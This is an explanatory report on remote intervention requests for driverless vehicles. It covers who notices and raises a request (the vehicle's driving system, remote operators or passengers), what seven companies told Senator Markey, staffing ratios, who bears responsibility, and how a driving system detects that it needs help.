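# Who or What Initiates a Remote Intervention Request for an Automated Vehicle

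## What a remote intervention request is and who can raise it

A driverless vehicle has nobody on board who can take over the driving. When its software cannot handle a situation, a person in a control centre, called a remote operator, can help over a mobile data link by identifying an object in the road, approving a way around an obstacle or, in some systems, driving the vehicle from a distance. A remote intervention request is the signal that starts the operator's involvement with a particular vehicle. The vehicle itself can send the signal, or a passenger can send it by pressing a call button. A remote operator can also step in without a request.

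The request matters when a few people look after many vehicles without watching them continuously, because a problem then reaches a person only if someone or something raises it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to its *Advice not control* (2026). That is one agent for roughly 43 vehicles. Waymo says the agents answer specific requests that the vehicles start and do not monitor them continuously.

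### The driving system and its limits

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights and horn. It excludes choosing a destination or departure time.

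Engineers build an ADS for a particular operational design domain (ODD), a set of conditions that can cover place, weather, time of day, traffic and type of road. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

The same standard grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and driverless taxis belong at Level 4. A Level 4 ADS drives only within its ODD, and when it cannot continue, it must be able to stop the vehicle without human help. This stopping manoeuvre, called the minimal risk manoeuvre, ends in the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state in which the risk of a crash is low but not zero. The vehicle may pull off the road, but it may also stop in the lane it was driving in.

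At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over, and the ADS alerts that person with what SAE International calls a "request to intervene". The term resembles "remote intervention request", but SAE uses it only for Level 3, where the design depends on a person responding. If nobody responds to a Level 4 vehicle, it should still reach a minimal risk condition by itself, though the trip ends there and the vehicle may block the lane for traffic behind it.

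A vehicle can reach its limits in three obvious ways. One is coming to the edge of its mapped area, for instance when a diversion leads out of the mapped district. This case is the easiest to foresee because the software can compare the route with the boundary in advance.

Conditions may also change on an ordinary route, as when fog comes down or police close a road, and the limit is then harder to place. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway system that needs visible lane markings. The system handles a short stretch of worn paint by using its map or following the car ahead, and alerts a human only when the markings stay unreadable for longer. The ADS itself determines when a temporary change has become serious enough to stop or hand over. It can get this wrong, and an ADS that misclassifies a closure as ordinary traffic will not send a request. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling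 Its Robotaxis* reported that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over their handling of closed freeway lanes and of junctions where a person directs the traffic. In an earlier incident, one of the vehicles had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

The failure of a component, such as a radar sensor or a computing module, is another trigger. SAE International treats it as separate from leaving the ODD, though people often count it as the same thing, because the road and the weather may be exactly what the engineers planned for. In both cases the response is a minimal risk manoeuvre. A severe enough failure, however, can disable the ADS altogether, and then a separate vehicle function has to stop the vehicle in its path. The vehicle may then be unable to request help, so somebody else has to notice.

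A vehicle can also need help well inside its ODD. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle meets unannounced roadworks and cannot find a way round them. In another, it stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and a person looking through its cameras sees that it is an empty bag.

### Assistance and driving

SAE International defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice by a remote person to a vehicle in driverless operation, so that the trip can continue when the ADS "encounters a situation it cannot manage". For example, the person might tell the vehicle that an object is a bag. The ADS performs the whole dynamic driving task during remote assistance. In remote driving, a remote driver performs in real time part or all of that task, or the response to a failure or an ODD exit, and has authority to overrule the ADS. For example, the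 driver might steer a broken-down delivery vehicle back to its yard over a wireless link.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by how the vehicle uses the operator's input. It divides the work of a driving system into sensing, planning and acting. The operator is assisting if the vehicle processes the input only while sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The equipment on the operator's desk therefore does not settle which is happening. In the paper's example, an operator with a steering wheel and pedals looks at a shadow that the vehicle has classified as an obstacle. If the software uses the operator's movements only to learn whether the vehicle can drive over the spot, the operator has assisted and the vehicle has done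 the driving.

Companies use this distinction when they describe their staff. US Senator Markey questioned seven operators in February 2026, and his office found that remote staff give approvals and clarifications to a system that remains responsible for driving. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote in a reply the office published that its specialists only inform and advise, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if and when it can. Waymo makes the same claim about its agents, except that a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

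Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects this line of defence. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the vehicle and its assistant together are acceptably safe. The test that Shi and colleagues propose determines only who performs the driving task at a given moment, and they accept that advice can still cause harm. If an assistant tells the ADS that an area is drivable, the ADS may ignore an object it had detected and so operate outside its ODD, where it can no longer reliably avoid collisions. They regard human monitoring as mandatory in that case.

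### What "remote intervention" means

The phrase "remote intervention" has no settled meaning. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines a "remote intervention operator" as a person outside the vehicle who may carry out the tasks of an on-board operator when it is safe, but may not drive. A 2021 French decree instead lists the actions that remote intervention covers: switching the system on or off; ordering, changing or interrupting a manoeuvre; approving one that the system proposes; and changing the route or the stops. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), which quotes both texts, stresses that the automated driving system (ADS) keeps the driving task at all times.

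*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase more narrowly, for acts that override the vehicle without cooperating with it or driving it. Examples include releasing a vehicle to drive, bringing it to a safe halt, switching it off and sounding its horn. In everyday speech, remote intervention can mean anything a distant person does to a vehicle, including steering it.

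From here on, "remote intervention" means any act by a remote operator that affects the vehicle, so watching a video feed does not count.

| Act by a remote operator | French decree | Wolf and colleagues | Meaning used here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes | Included | Excluded (remote assistance) | Included |
| Ordering the vehicle to stop | Included | Included | Included |
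| Changing the route | Included | Excluded (fleet management) | Included |
| Steering from a distance | Excluded | Excluded (remote driving) | Included |

Job titles vary just as much. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) reports that Waymo uses "fleet response", Aurora "teleassist" and Zoox "TeleGuidance" for much the same work. The paper uses "remote operator" as the general term for both remote assistants and remote drivers.

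### One episode from start to finish

Wolf and colleagues use a state diagram to show what can happen when, for example, a driverless taxi comes upon roadworks missing from its map. The diagram charts the states a vehicle can be in and the steps between them. They based it on the literature and discussions among experts, and it still needs testing on real roads.

When the ADS detects that it cannot calculate a valid path, for example past cones blocking the lane, it sends a request to the control centre. It can send the request while the vehicle is still moving through an uncertain situation, so that an operator starts watching. If it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, the request follows automatically unless an operator is already connected.

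Waymo (2024) describes an ADS that keeps working with whatever information it has while it waits for help, because the scene may change, for example if a worker moves the cones. The company states that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of such situations without assistance. A request is unneeded if the vehicle could have handled the situation alone. The opposite error is a missed request, where the vehicle needed help but did not request it.

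In the control centre that Wolf and colleagues describe, a fleet manager oversees many vehicles, ranks their requests and passes driving problems to a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. The operator connects to the vehicle and works out the situation from video, vehicle data and maps. The operator may then approve a path that the vehicle proposes, suggest a different one, classify an unknown object or, where the system and the law allow it, take over the driving.

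Shi and colleagues explain that under German law, a vehicle receiving remote assistance must verify a manoeuvre and can reject it, or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, if someone might be at risk. A remote driver's commands do not go through the same planning check, though vehicle-side software can block steering inputs that might lead to a collision.

If all goes well, the taxi drives round the cones while the operator watches. The operator then closes the session and the taxi continues unwatched. If no manoeuvre works, the taxi stays where it is, the operator switches off the ADS, and a field worker goes out to remove the taxi.

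Noticing, asking, deciding and executing are separate jobs in this sequence, and they need not fall to the same party:

| Situation | Notices | Asks | Decides | Executes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roadworks block the lane and the operator suggests a path | ADS | ADS | Remote operator, subject to the ADS's check | ADS |
| A vehicle behaves oddly but reports nothing | Fleet manager | Fleet manager | Remote operator | ADS |
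| News arrives of a crash ahead on the route | Remote operator | Nobody | Remote operator | ADS |
| A passenger falls ill and calls | Passenger | Passenger | Remote operator | ADS |
| A vehicle breaks down and a remote driver takes it to its yard | ADS | ADS | Remote driver | Remote driver |

An episode can stall at any handover. For example, a passenger may see the danger but have no button to press, or an operator may understand the scene but send an answer that the ADS cannot use.

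### The three initiators

The initiator is the person or system that detects a problem and so gets the remote operator involved. The French Ministry for Transportation lists three: the system, when it detects that it is about to leave its ODD or exceed its capabilities; the remote operator, when they judge that the system needs help; and a passenger, when they report a hazard or ask for assistance. Any of them can initiate a request while the vehicle is moving or after it has stopped.

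In the ministry's scheme, the system and the operator can both respond to hazards outside the vehicle, technical failures, gaps in the system's abilities and trouble in the cabin. For passengers, the ministry lists only outside hazards and trouble in the cabin. A passenger can directly order only a safety stop in an emergency, and anything further has to go through the operator.

Shi and colleagues distinguish reactive interventions, which respond to a request from the vehicle, from proactive ones, which begin when a remote operator identifies a need while monitoring. Either kind can be remote assistance or remote driving. Waymo's agents work reactively because they wait for requests. *A Survey on Remote Operation of Road Vehicles* (Amador, Aramrattana and Vinel, 2022) gives a proactive example in which an operator learns of an accident further along the route and reroutes the vehicle. SAE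 International's definition of remote assistance covers both kinds, since it requires an event but does not specify who must detect it.

A passenger's call doesn't fit well as either reactive or proactive intervention, because the vehicle has not requested help and the operator has not noticed a problem. The list of three initiators is therefore the safer starting point for designing a service, since a plan that covers only reactive and proactive intervention can leave out the call button.

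An operator who sees a need to intervene usually has nobody to ask and just opens a session with the vehicle and acts, so it is also slightly misleading to say that an operator "initiates a request". The exception is a control centre that splits the roles. In the scheme of Wolf and colleagues, a fleet manager who sees unexpected behaviour that the vehicle has not reported calls in a remote operator. That request can sit in a queue or go unanswered, just as a vehicle's can. An operator who opens a session directly avoids the queue, but can do so only if they happen to be looking at the right vehicle.

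## Deciding whose job it is to notice that help is needed

A person or a piece of software must have the job of noticing when a vehicle needs help, because a service cannot rely on an operator happening to look at the right vehicle. Choosing an initiator means assigning this job, and the choice largely determines how many staff a company needs and who is at fault when nobody reacts.

### Six roles and a test

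Koopman argues in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* (July 2026) that "driver or assistant?" is the wrong question to ask about remote staff. He lists six roles that people play around an automated machine. Each role can be filled on site or remotely, and one person may hold several.

| Role | What the person does | What sets the work off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the vehicle's motion, such as steering | Nothing, because the work never stops |
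| Supervisor | Watches the automation and intervenes when necessary | The supervisor's own observation |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan | A request from the system |
| Incident responder | Deals with a crash, a stuck vehicle or a passenger's problem | An incident |
| Standby | Waits, ready to take on another role | An assignment |
| Maintainer | Charges, cleans, repairs and diagnoses | A schedule or a fault warning |

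Koopman distinguishes the supervisor from the decider by who is supposed to notice the problem. A person who must notice it and intervene is a supervisor, even if their only control is a stop button. If the automation must notice the problem and then ask for help, he calls the person's role "Decide & Approve".

When a street floods, a company may expect its staff to see the water on video and stop the vehicle, or it may expect the software to detect the water and prompt staff to decide whether to go on. The staff and their equipment could be the same in either case. If the company has never written down which it expects, the staff may assume that the vehicle will prompt them while the engineers assume that somebody is watching.

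A supervisor has to watch all the time because they get no signal when they need to act, while a decider can look away between requests but must stay somewhat alert. Koopman puts people who are waiting for work in the standby role and expects them to stay alert enough to react within a set time, so someone has to decide what that time is.

Staffing depends on who has to notice that a vehicle needs help. Deciders can work from a shared pool, and they need not all have the same qualifications as long as the company can sort requests and send each to the right person. Supervisors, however, are tied to particular vehicles. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021), written by the British research company TRL for the Project Endeavour trial programme, reports on 17 interviews with developers, researchers, regulators and others. The interviewees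 thought that a safety driver moved to a remote desk could not watch several vehicles at once, because that person would have to detect any malfunction and stop the vehicle.

This choice also affects who is to blame. A supervisor is answerable for what they fail to notice, whereas a decider is answerable only for the answers they give. If an ADS mistakes a closed road for an open one and never requests help, the fault lies with the system and the company that deployed it, not with any decider. Koopman calls it unjust to scapegoat an operator for an inherently unsafe way of running the service, which is a reason not to say afterwards that the staff should have been watching. He wants any responsibility placed on people to respect the limits of human performance, and he objects to making injured people work out whether a human or a product failed before they can get redress.

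Whether a request needs a decider or an incident responder depends on the question. A decider can answer "Is that traffic light red or green?", but "What do I do now?" calls for open-ended problem-solving, perhaps with a crew on the street, and a person trained only to pick between two options may not be able to help. Koopman calls a stuck vehicle an incident because, in his view, an ADS should never get stuck inside its ODD, so either something has forced it out or its design has a gap. SAE International, by contrast, treats unannounced roadworks inside the ODD as an ordinary occasion for remote assistance. Koopman's view is more useful to a safety engineer because it treats every such request as a report of something to fix.

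### Dividing the job between a fleet manager and a remote operator

Wolf and colleagues describe a control centre that splits the job of noticing that help is needed between software and a person. In the normal state they aim for, no remote operator watches the vehicle. The ADS sends status data, such as the vehicle's position, to the control centre, where the fleet manager looks for odd behaviour or inconsistent values.

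They use two people because of mental workload. They cite Dix and colleagues, who argue that one person cannot support a vehicle and oversee a fleet at the same time because building up an understanding of the scene around the vehicle takes too much effort. In a small fleet, one person could hold both posts, but a fleet manager who takes over a vehicle becomes a remote operator, and someone else would then have to watch the other vehicles.

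The fleet manager is a limited supervisor by Koopman's test, because they have to notice things that the vehicle has not reported. Status data can show that a vehicle has stopped for too long or strayed from its route, but they are much less likely to show that it is about to misread a traffic light. Wolf and colleagues also keep safety-critical decisions away from the fleet manager. They consider letting the manager order a vehicle to stop, which takes little time, but are unsure whether someone watching a whole fleet would understand the situation well enough. Anyone who adopts this split should therefore list the abnormalities that the fleet manager is expected to catch, because "monitors the fleet" is too vague to show which problems are left to the vehicle.

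Wolf and colleagues cite the TRL report when they say that help requested by the vehicle is preferable to help offered by an operator who has been watching. That report is now a historical source, written when there was no known trial on UK public roads without a safety driver on board. It allows for both reactive and proactive assistance, and its reasons concern remote assistance in general. It says that assistance should never be so urgent that safety depends on an instant response, and that assistance therefore makes lighter demands on monitoring than remote driving does, for example in Kalaiyarasan and colleagues' requirements for delay, bandwidth and data.

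These are good practical reasons for a control centre to wait for requests, which is cheaper and easier to engineer than watching. They do not show that waiting catches more problems, and neither paper compares how well the two arrangements do this. The case for waiting also depends on two conditions, both of which appear in the TRL report.

The vehicle must be able to keep itself safe until somebody answers. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues consider intermittent supervision suitable only for vehicles that can reach a minimal risk condition on their own, which a Level 4 vehicle should be able to do.

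The vehicle must also recognise that it is in trouble, and this condition is harder to meet. The report lists the risk that an ADS may not recognise that it has left its ODD and may keep driving unsafely. An operator who waits for a request cannot help then. Even a vehicle that detects a problem can misjudge it. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes how a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company backed by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and sent a crash alert to its operations centre. But the vehicle had misdiagnosed the crash. It began to pull over without waiting for a reply, before anyone could act on the alert, and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath.

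The preference for reactive help makes sense when a vehicle detects that it has a problem and can wait. But some vehicles may need help without requesting it, and the preference doesn't rule out having a person or system watch for them.

The TRL report is less clear about whether a remote assistant has to watch for problems. It says that people remotely controlling a vehicle must always monitor it, stay ready to intervene and stop it in an emergency, but it does not give remote assistants these duties. Yet it also says that assistance can be proactive, in response to monitoring. Together, these passages allow assistants to act on what they see but don't require them to monitor. Assistants who do act on what they see may well prevent some accidents, but a safety case (a company's structured argument that its service is safe enough) should give this little weight, because no one is required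 to be watching.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

The replies that Senator Markey received between 17 February and 26 March 2026 show how US companies assign the job. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that Aurora's specialists respond to triggers from a truck. If nobody answers, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. The other six companies all insisted on the term "assistance", but they differed in how they assign the job.

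| Company | Who may start a session | Do remote staff watch vehicles between requests? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | The truck | Not stated |
| May Mobility | Unclear; the company writes that its team "initiates sessions" | Not stated |
| Motional | The vehicle | Not stated |
| Nuro | Unclear; staff help when a vehicle meets something uncertain or unusual | Perhaps; the company writes that they "supervise vehicles" |
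| Tesla | The ADS or a rider | No, they watch the queue of requests |
| Waymo | The ADS | No |
| Zoox | The ADS | Yes, but they give guidance only on request |

Waymo is the most explicit in ruling out supervision. It wrote in its letter to the senator that its agents do not passively monitor vehicles "with the expectation to identify when intervention is needed", which is almost how Koopman later put it. Waymo's ADS may request more context even when it could confidently proceed.

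Tesla is the only one of the seven that says riders can start a session, and it lets them talk to an operator over an audio link. Its operators cannot connect to a vehicle at will, because internal software assigns every connection. This keeps staff from meddling and leaves a clear record of why each session began. By Tesla's description, it also means that an operator who learned of a danger ahead would have no direct way to step in.

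Zoox's arrangement is the hardest to classify. Its staff, whom it calls tacticians, monitor the robotaxis in the fleet but are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. Zoox does not explain what a tactician should do on seeing a robotaxi head into trouble without sending one. If tacticians must act, they are supervisors, and the company needs enough of them to watch properly. The monitoring has some other purpose, such as planning or customer service, if they are not allowed to act.

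May Mobility's wording could mean that agents open sessions unasked, or only that a session counts as started once an agent responds to the vehicle. Elsewhere in its reply, the company says its agents suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes. When Koopman uses "supervise", the word implies a duty to notice, but a policy officer may have used it more loosely in Nuro's reply. Neither company's phrase is strong evidence that its agents are responsible for noticing when a vehicle needs help.

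Motional describes a vehicle that recognises an unusual situation, stops safely and sends a request with a proposed plan. Motional also says that an agent may direct the vehicle to move or stop in limited circumstances, such as an emergency scene, but does not say who starts that exchange. Its agents see only the outside of the vehicle and have no access to cabin cameras or sound, so Motional has to give somebody else the job of noticing that a passenger has fallen ill.

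These are the companies' own accounts, addressed to a critical senator. Waymo's head of operations signed its letter, and people in policy, government relations or legal roles signed the other six. Waymo's account has some outside support from a 2025 audit of its remote assistance programme by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which visited one of the sites for several days and, according to Waymo, confirmed that the work followed industry best practice. The audit covered whether the activities counted as remote assistance or remote driving, which is a separate question from whether anyone notices when a vehicle fails to request help.

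None of the seven companies clearly gives a remote person the duty to spot a vehicle that needs help but hasn't detected this itself. In practice, the companies rely on the ADS to detect its limits, and on crash alerts, riders, police officers or passers-by to catch some of what it misses.

### What the staffing figures allow

Waymo's published numbers make it possible to check its claim that nobody watches the vehicles. In February 2026, the company reported 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo treats its actual operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, and this estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the 3,000 vehicles will have been parked or charging, but the 70 agents include the team that handles crashes and talks to the police, so fewer people were free for ordinary requests.

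Counting rides instead of vehicles avoids the problem of parked vehicles. Seventy agents on duty at all times provide about 11,760 hours of work a week (70 × 168). Waymo gave over 400,000 rides a week at the time, which leaves at most 106 seconds of agent time per ride. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about ten miles per ride including those without a passenger, and an agent cannot watch ten miles of city driving in 106 seconds.

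Continuous watching would need a much larger workforce. At one person per vehicle, the standard that TRL's interviewees had in mind for a remote safety driver, 3,000 vehicles on the road would take 3,000 people on duty. Even if one person could watch ten vehicles, Waymo would need 300 people, more than four times the number it had. These figures are stronger evidence for Waymo's statement than the wording of its letter. They don't show whether software at the control centre monitors the fleet and alerts a person, as a fleet manager's tools might.

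As an ADS improves, each agent should also be able to serve more vehicles under decision and approval, because each vehicle makes fewer requests. Waymo reports that improvements to its ADS have reduced the number of requests per mile. Supervision offers no such saving, because a supervisor has to watch for the same number of hours however good the system is. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason, apart from any safety argument, to have the vehicle detect when it needs help.

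A high number of vehicles per agent is, by itself, weak evidence about safety. Seventy agents may be plenty or far too few, depending on how often vehicles request help and how long each answer takes. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds" but keeps the frequency of requests confidential. But a company with 43 vehicles per agent cannot fairly blame an agent for failing to notice something on the road.

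### Whether the person who answers is responsible for safety

An agent with no duty to notice may still have a duty to answer well, and the industry and its critics disagree on this point. The industry's position comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of companies that develop automated vehicles. Its best practice for remote assistance (AVSC, 2023) describes vehicles that encounter conditions beyond their design, called triggers, and can then request guidance from a person who has no direct control. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Darcyne Foldenauer, a director at the consortium, gave the job of noticing to the machine, explaining that the system "recognizes that something is different and sends a request".

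The best practice states, in a disputed sentence, that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (dynamic driving task). Aurora, which says it led the work on these definitions, repeated the point almost word for word to Senator Markey, and Waymo cited the same document.

The AVSC sentence works well as a definition. If a remote person performs the driving task, the industry calls it remote driving, so remote assistance does not include driving. The vocabulary from BSI (2023), the British standards body, makes a similar distinction more carefully. It excludes the dynamic driving task, the fallback and any "immediate safety critical interventions". The word "immediate" leaves room for answers that affect safety without being urgent. People go wrong when they read the AVSC sentence as a claim about consequences and conclude that an assistant's mistake cannot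 hurt anyone.

Koopman attributes that conclusion to the industry and rejects it. He argues that if the system were sure enough to act, it would not need to request help. The answer must therefore affect what the vehicle does, and the person answering must take due care. He adds that identifying objects and reading traffic signals, both standard examples of remote assistance, are part of the driving task, though not all of it.

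Waymo's account weakens the first step of this argument. Waymo says its ADS sometimes requests help when it could confidently proceed, and resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Koopman responds to the claim that the system only asks out of caution by arguing that requests would be pointless if no reply could ever change the vehicle's behaviour, and that a person whose reply does change it has a part in whatever follows. His conclusion still holds in a narrower form, that agents bear some responsibility for the replies the vehicle uses. The vehicle may use replies to only a small share of its requests.

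The companies' other defence is that the ADS checks every suggestion and can refuse it. This protects against some errors. Waymo published a video of a vehicle that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter it. The check is weaker when the ADS requests help with something it could not identify, such as the colour of a traffic light, because it has little information with which to correct a wrong reply.

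Such an error happened in January 2024, when a Waymo robotaxi drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, according to Koopman's earlier article. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the robotaxi, but no injuries were reported. This case disproves the claim that wrong answers never cause danger, though it doesn't show how often they do.

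The companies' own rules also suggest that remote agents' answers affect safety. Waymo immediately revokes an agent's certification for a mistake and requires retraining, and it randomly tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. May Mobility dismisses agents whose errors are serious or persistent. Tesla used the strongest wording, telling the senator that Tesla's operators "are responsible for ensuring safe trip progression" once the ADS has asked for help. In August 2026 the consortium followed up with guidance on the training, qualification and human factors of remote assistants, which lists greater public trust as an aim (AVSC, 2026). So much care would be odd if the agents' work had no bearing on safety, although a company could call it extra caution.

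Koopman's argument does not require the individual agent to carry most of the blame. In the earlier article he prefers to hold the manufacturer accountable for negligent driving whenever the computer is engaged, even if bad advice caused it, because the computer accepted the advice. He warns strongly against shifting responsibility onto assistants, which would make them what he and others call a moral crumple zone, humans whose main function is to absorb the blame for a machine's failure. In the 2026 article he asks that the person, and any employer, be accountable for performing the role reasonably.

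The two positions are compatible if the agent is responsible for answering carefully and the company is responsible for the agent's working conditions. Waymo, for example, measures its agents on both correctness and handling time. An agent who hurries and misreads a scene has made a mistake, but if the time target or a poor camera view made the mistake likely, whoever designed the job bears much of the fault.

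## Making the vehicle ask at the right moment

When a company relies on the ADS to notice trouble, its service depends on how well the software does so. An ADS can run several detectors at once, each for a different sign of trouble, and send a request when any of them fires. Five techniques cover most of what the software can check, though companies may combine them differently.

### How an ADS can detect that it needs help

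The simplest detector is a set of rules. Engineers describe the ODD as a list of measurable attributes with limits, such as the edge of the map, a top speed or the heaviest rain in which the vehicle may drive. The software compares current readings with those limits many times a second. An international standard, ISO 34503, gives manufacturers a common format for such lists (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). The standard groups the attributes under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements.

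Rule checks work best for map boundaries because the software can calculate the time left before the vehicle reaches one. At 30 mph, a boundary half a mile ahead is one minute away. Weather limits are harder to check because a reading can hover around the limit. Brettin and colleagues imagine an ODD that requires humidity below 90%. When humidity is close to 90%, the vehicle could repeatedly leave and re-enter its ODD, perhaps without detecting it. They leave the solution to later work, but control engineers usually handle such cases with two limits. For example, the vehicle might stop driving itself at 90% and resume only below 85%.

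A rule check misses anything that the engineers left off the list or that no sensor measures. Mistakes elsewhere in the system also affect its result. The ADS can check "no faster than 25 mph" by reading its speed from the wheels, but to check "no roadworks" it has to recognise roadworks from signs, cones and machinery. If the perception software, which turns sensor data into a model of the surroundings, does not recognise the roadworks, the vehicle passes the check.

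In self-diagnosis, the vehicle checks itself for faults. Each component sends a regular signal to show that it is running, and the software compares sensors that cover the same area. If a camera shows an empty road while the radar detects a lorry, this suggests that one of them is faulty or dirty. Brettin and colleagues describe a proposal by Colwell and others in which a fault that shortens a sensor's range shrinks the ODD, so that the vehicle can continue within narrower limits instead of stopping. These checks catch broken, blocked and overheated parts, but they miss cases where the software misinterprets data from a healthy sensor or where low sun blinds two cameras in the same way. The vehicle also has to monitor its data link, because it cannot send a request if the link fails.

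Uncertainty measures estimate how uncertain the perception software's output is. A neural network that classifies objects gives a score to every category, and if an object scores 55% as a traffic cone and 40% as a child in an orange coat, the classification should be checked. Engineers can also train several networks separately and run them on the same image. If the results differ, the image is probably hard to classify. Novelty detection compares the scene with the network's training data and flags a scene that is very different from all of it, such as a road strewn with furniture.

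Both methods can catch things that nobody thought to write a rule for, but neither handles confident mistakes well. A network can give the wrong category a score of 99%, and separately trained networks can make the same error if they learned from similar data. Novelty detection also has trouble with familiar objects whose arrangement carries the meaning. For example, a line of cones slanting across a lane means that the lane is closed, but a detector that looks for unusual objects may not flag it because cones are common in road data sets. Harmless but unusual objects, such as a carnival float, trigger unneeded requests.

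The planner, which chooses the vehicle's path, can also trigger a request. It generates many candidate paths and discards those that break a constraint, for example by hitting something, mounting a kerb or crossing a solid line. If none is left, the vehicle needs either a different plan or permission to break a constraint. Requests for permission seem to be common at May Mobility, whose remote agents can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", according to the company's reply to Senator Markey. The planner reliably detects a blocked road if the perception software has found the obstacle. It doesn't trigger a request when a permitted path exists but is the wrong one to take, such as a gap between two cones.

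The last technique is a timer. It starts when the vehicle stops making progress without an accepted reason, such as a red light, and triggers a request after a set period. Because it works without identifying the problem, it can catch causes that the engineers didn't anticipate. It should measure progress along the route and not just speed, or a vehicle that circles the same block will keep resetting it. A long goods train at a level crossing can trigger an unnecessary request. The timer's main drawback is that it triggers a request only after the vehicle is stuck and may have been blocking traffic for a while. It also doesn't detect a vehicle that is moving in the wrong place with high confidence.

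### Before the boundary, on the move or after stopping

A vehicle can send its request before it reaches a known boundary, while it is driving through an uncertain situation, or after a minimal risk manoeuvre has brought it to a stop. The choice depends on how much warning the detectors give and where the vehicle would end up if nobody answered.

Planned requests are the most comfortable for everyone. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, consider a driverless lorry that runs between depots, mostly on motorways. It might drive itself on the motorway and have a remote driver take over on the surface streets at either end. Both ends of the motorway stretch are known in advance, so the control centre can have someone ready. Hans and Walter add that a planned handover can also cover times of day when the ADS should not drive. If no one is free, the vehicle can stop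 while still inside its ODD, the conditions it was designed for.

Temporary changes such as roadworks and crashes seldom allow this. Hans and Walter regard them as the hardest part of the ODD because nobody can predict the form they will take. A request sent while the vehicle is still moving gives the operator some time to look around. It also lets the vehicle withdraw the request if the scene clears, which is how Waymo says most of its requests end. But a vehicle at 65 mph travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so an answer that takes that long may concern a place it has already passed. Waymo told Senator Markey that its requests are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time.

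If a vehicle stops before asking for help, the operator gets a steady view of the scene. Motional told the senator that its remote sessions typically take place while the vehicle is stationary or moving very slowly. Hans and Walter argue that remote assistance always requires a stop, because an assistant cannot take over the driving, whereas a remote driver can do so while the vehicle is moving. They consider this a serious disadvantage because the stop interrupts the trip and the traffic behind the vehicle.

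This is too strong as a general claim. Waymo's vehicles keep driving while they wait for advice, and the control centre that Wolf and colleagues describe accepts requests from moving vehicles. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the paper analyses a hypothetical lorry service without testing it on the road. The argument is stronger when the difficulty goes on for miles, because an assistant can tell a vehicle how to get round one obstacle but would have to keep giving it new instructions on a long road without lane markings.

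### When stopping first is unsafe

Brettin and colleagues explain that an ADS cannot simply stop and request help whenever it is in doubt, because stopping is not always safe. A minimal risk condition is the outcome of a manoeuvre that aims to reduce risk, but the remaining risk may still be higher than society accepts. They distinguish this from a safe state, in which no unreasonable risk remains. A vehicle that brakes without taking account of its surroundings may end up in either state, or crash.

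The vehicle behind is the most obvious danger. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its data link on a city street and brakes in a straight line. They varied how hard it braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and found that a rear-end collision was highly probable even when the car braked no harder than a person would. A following driver would be just as surprised by an ADS that stopped because of uncertainty as by a car that lost its link. Brettin and colleagues also cite BSI guidance that a straight-line stop is unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many situations.

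Where the vehicle stops can matter as much as how hard it brakes. In the main example from Brettin and colleagues, an ADS comes to a construction site outside its ODD and requests help, and an operator guides the vehicle through. Halfway through, the connection drops, and the ADS has to stop the vehicle without the operator's help in surroundings it was not built to handle. It might hit a construction worker, or brake at full force in front of another car. Brettin and colleagues call this an undefined state, because nobody has designed the vehicle's behavior there. Stopping at the entrance to the site, where the ADS was still inside its ODD, would have been much less dangerous.

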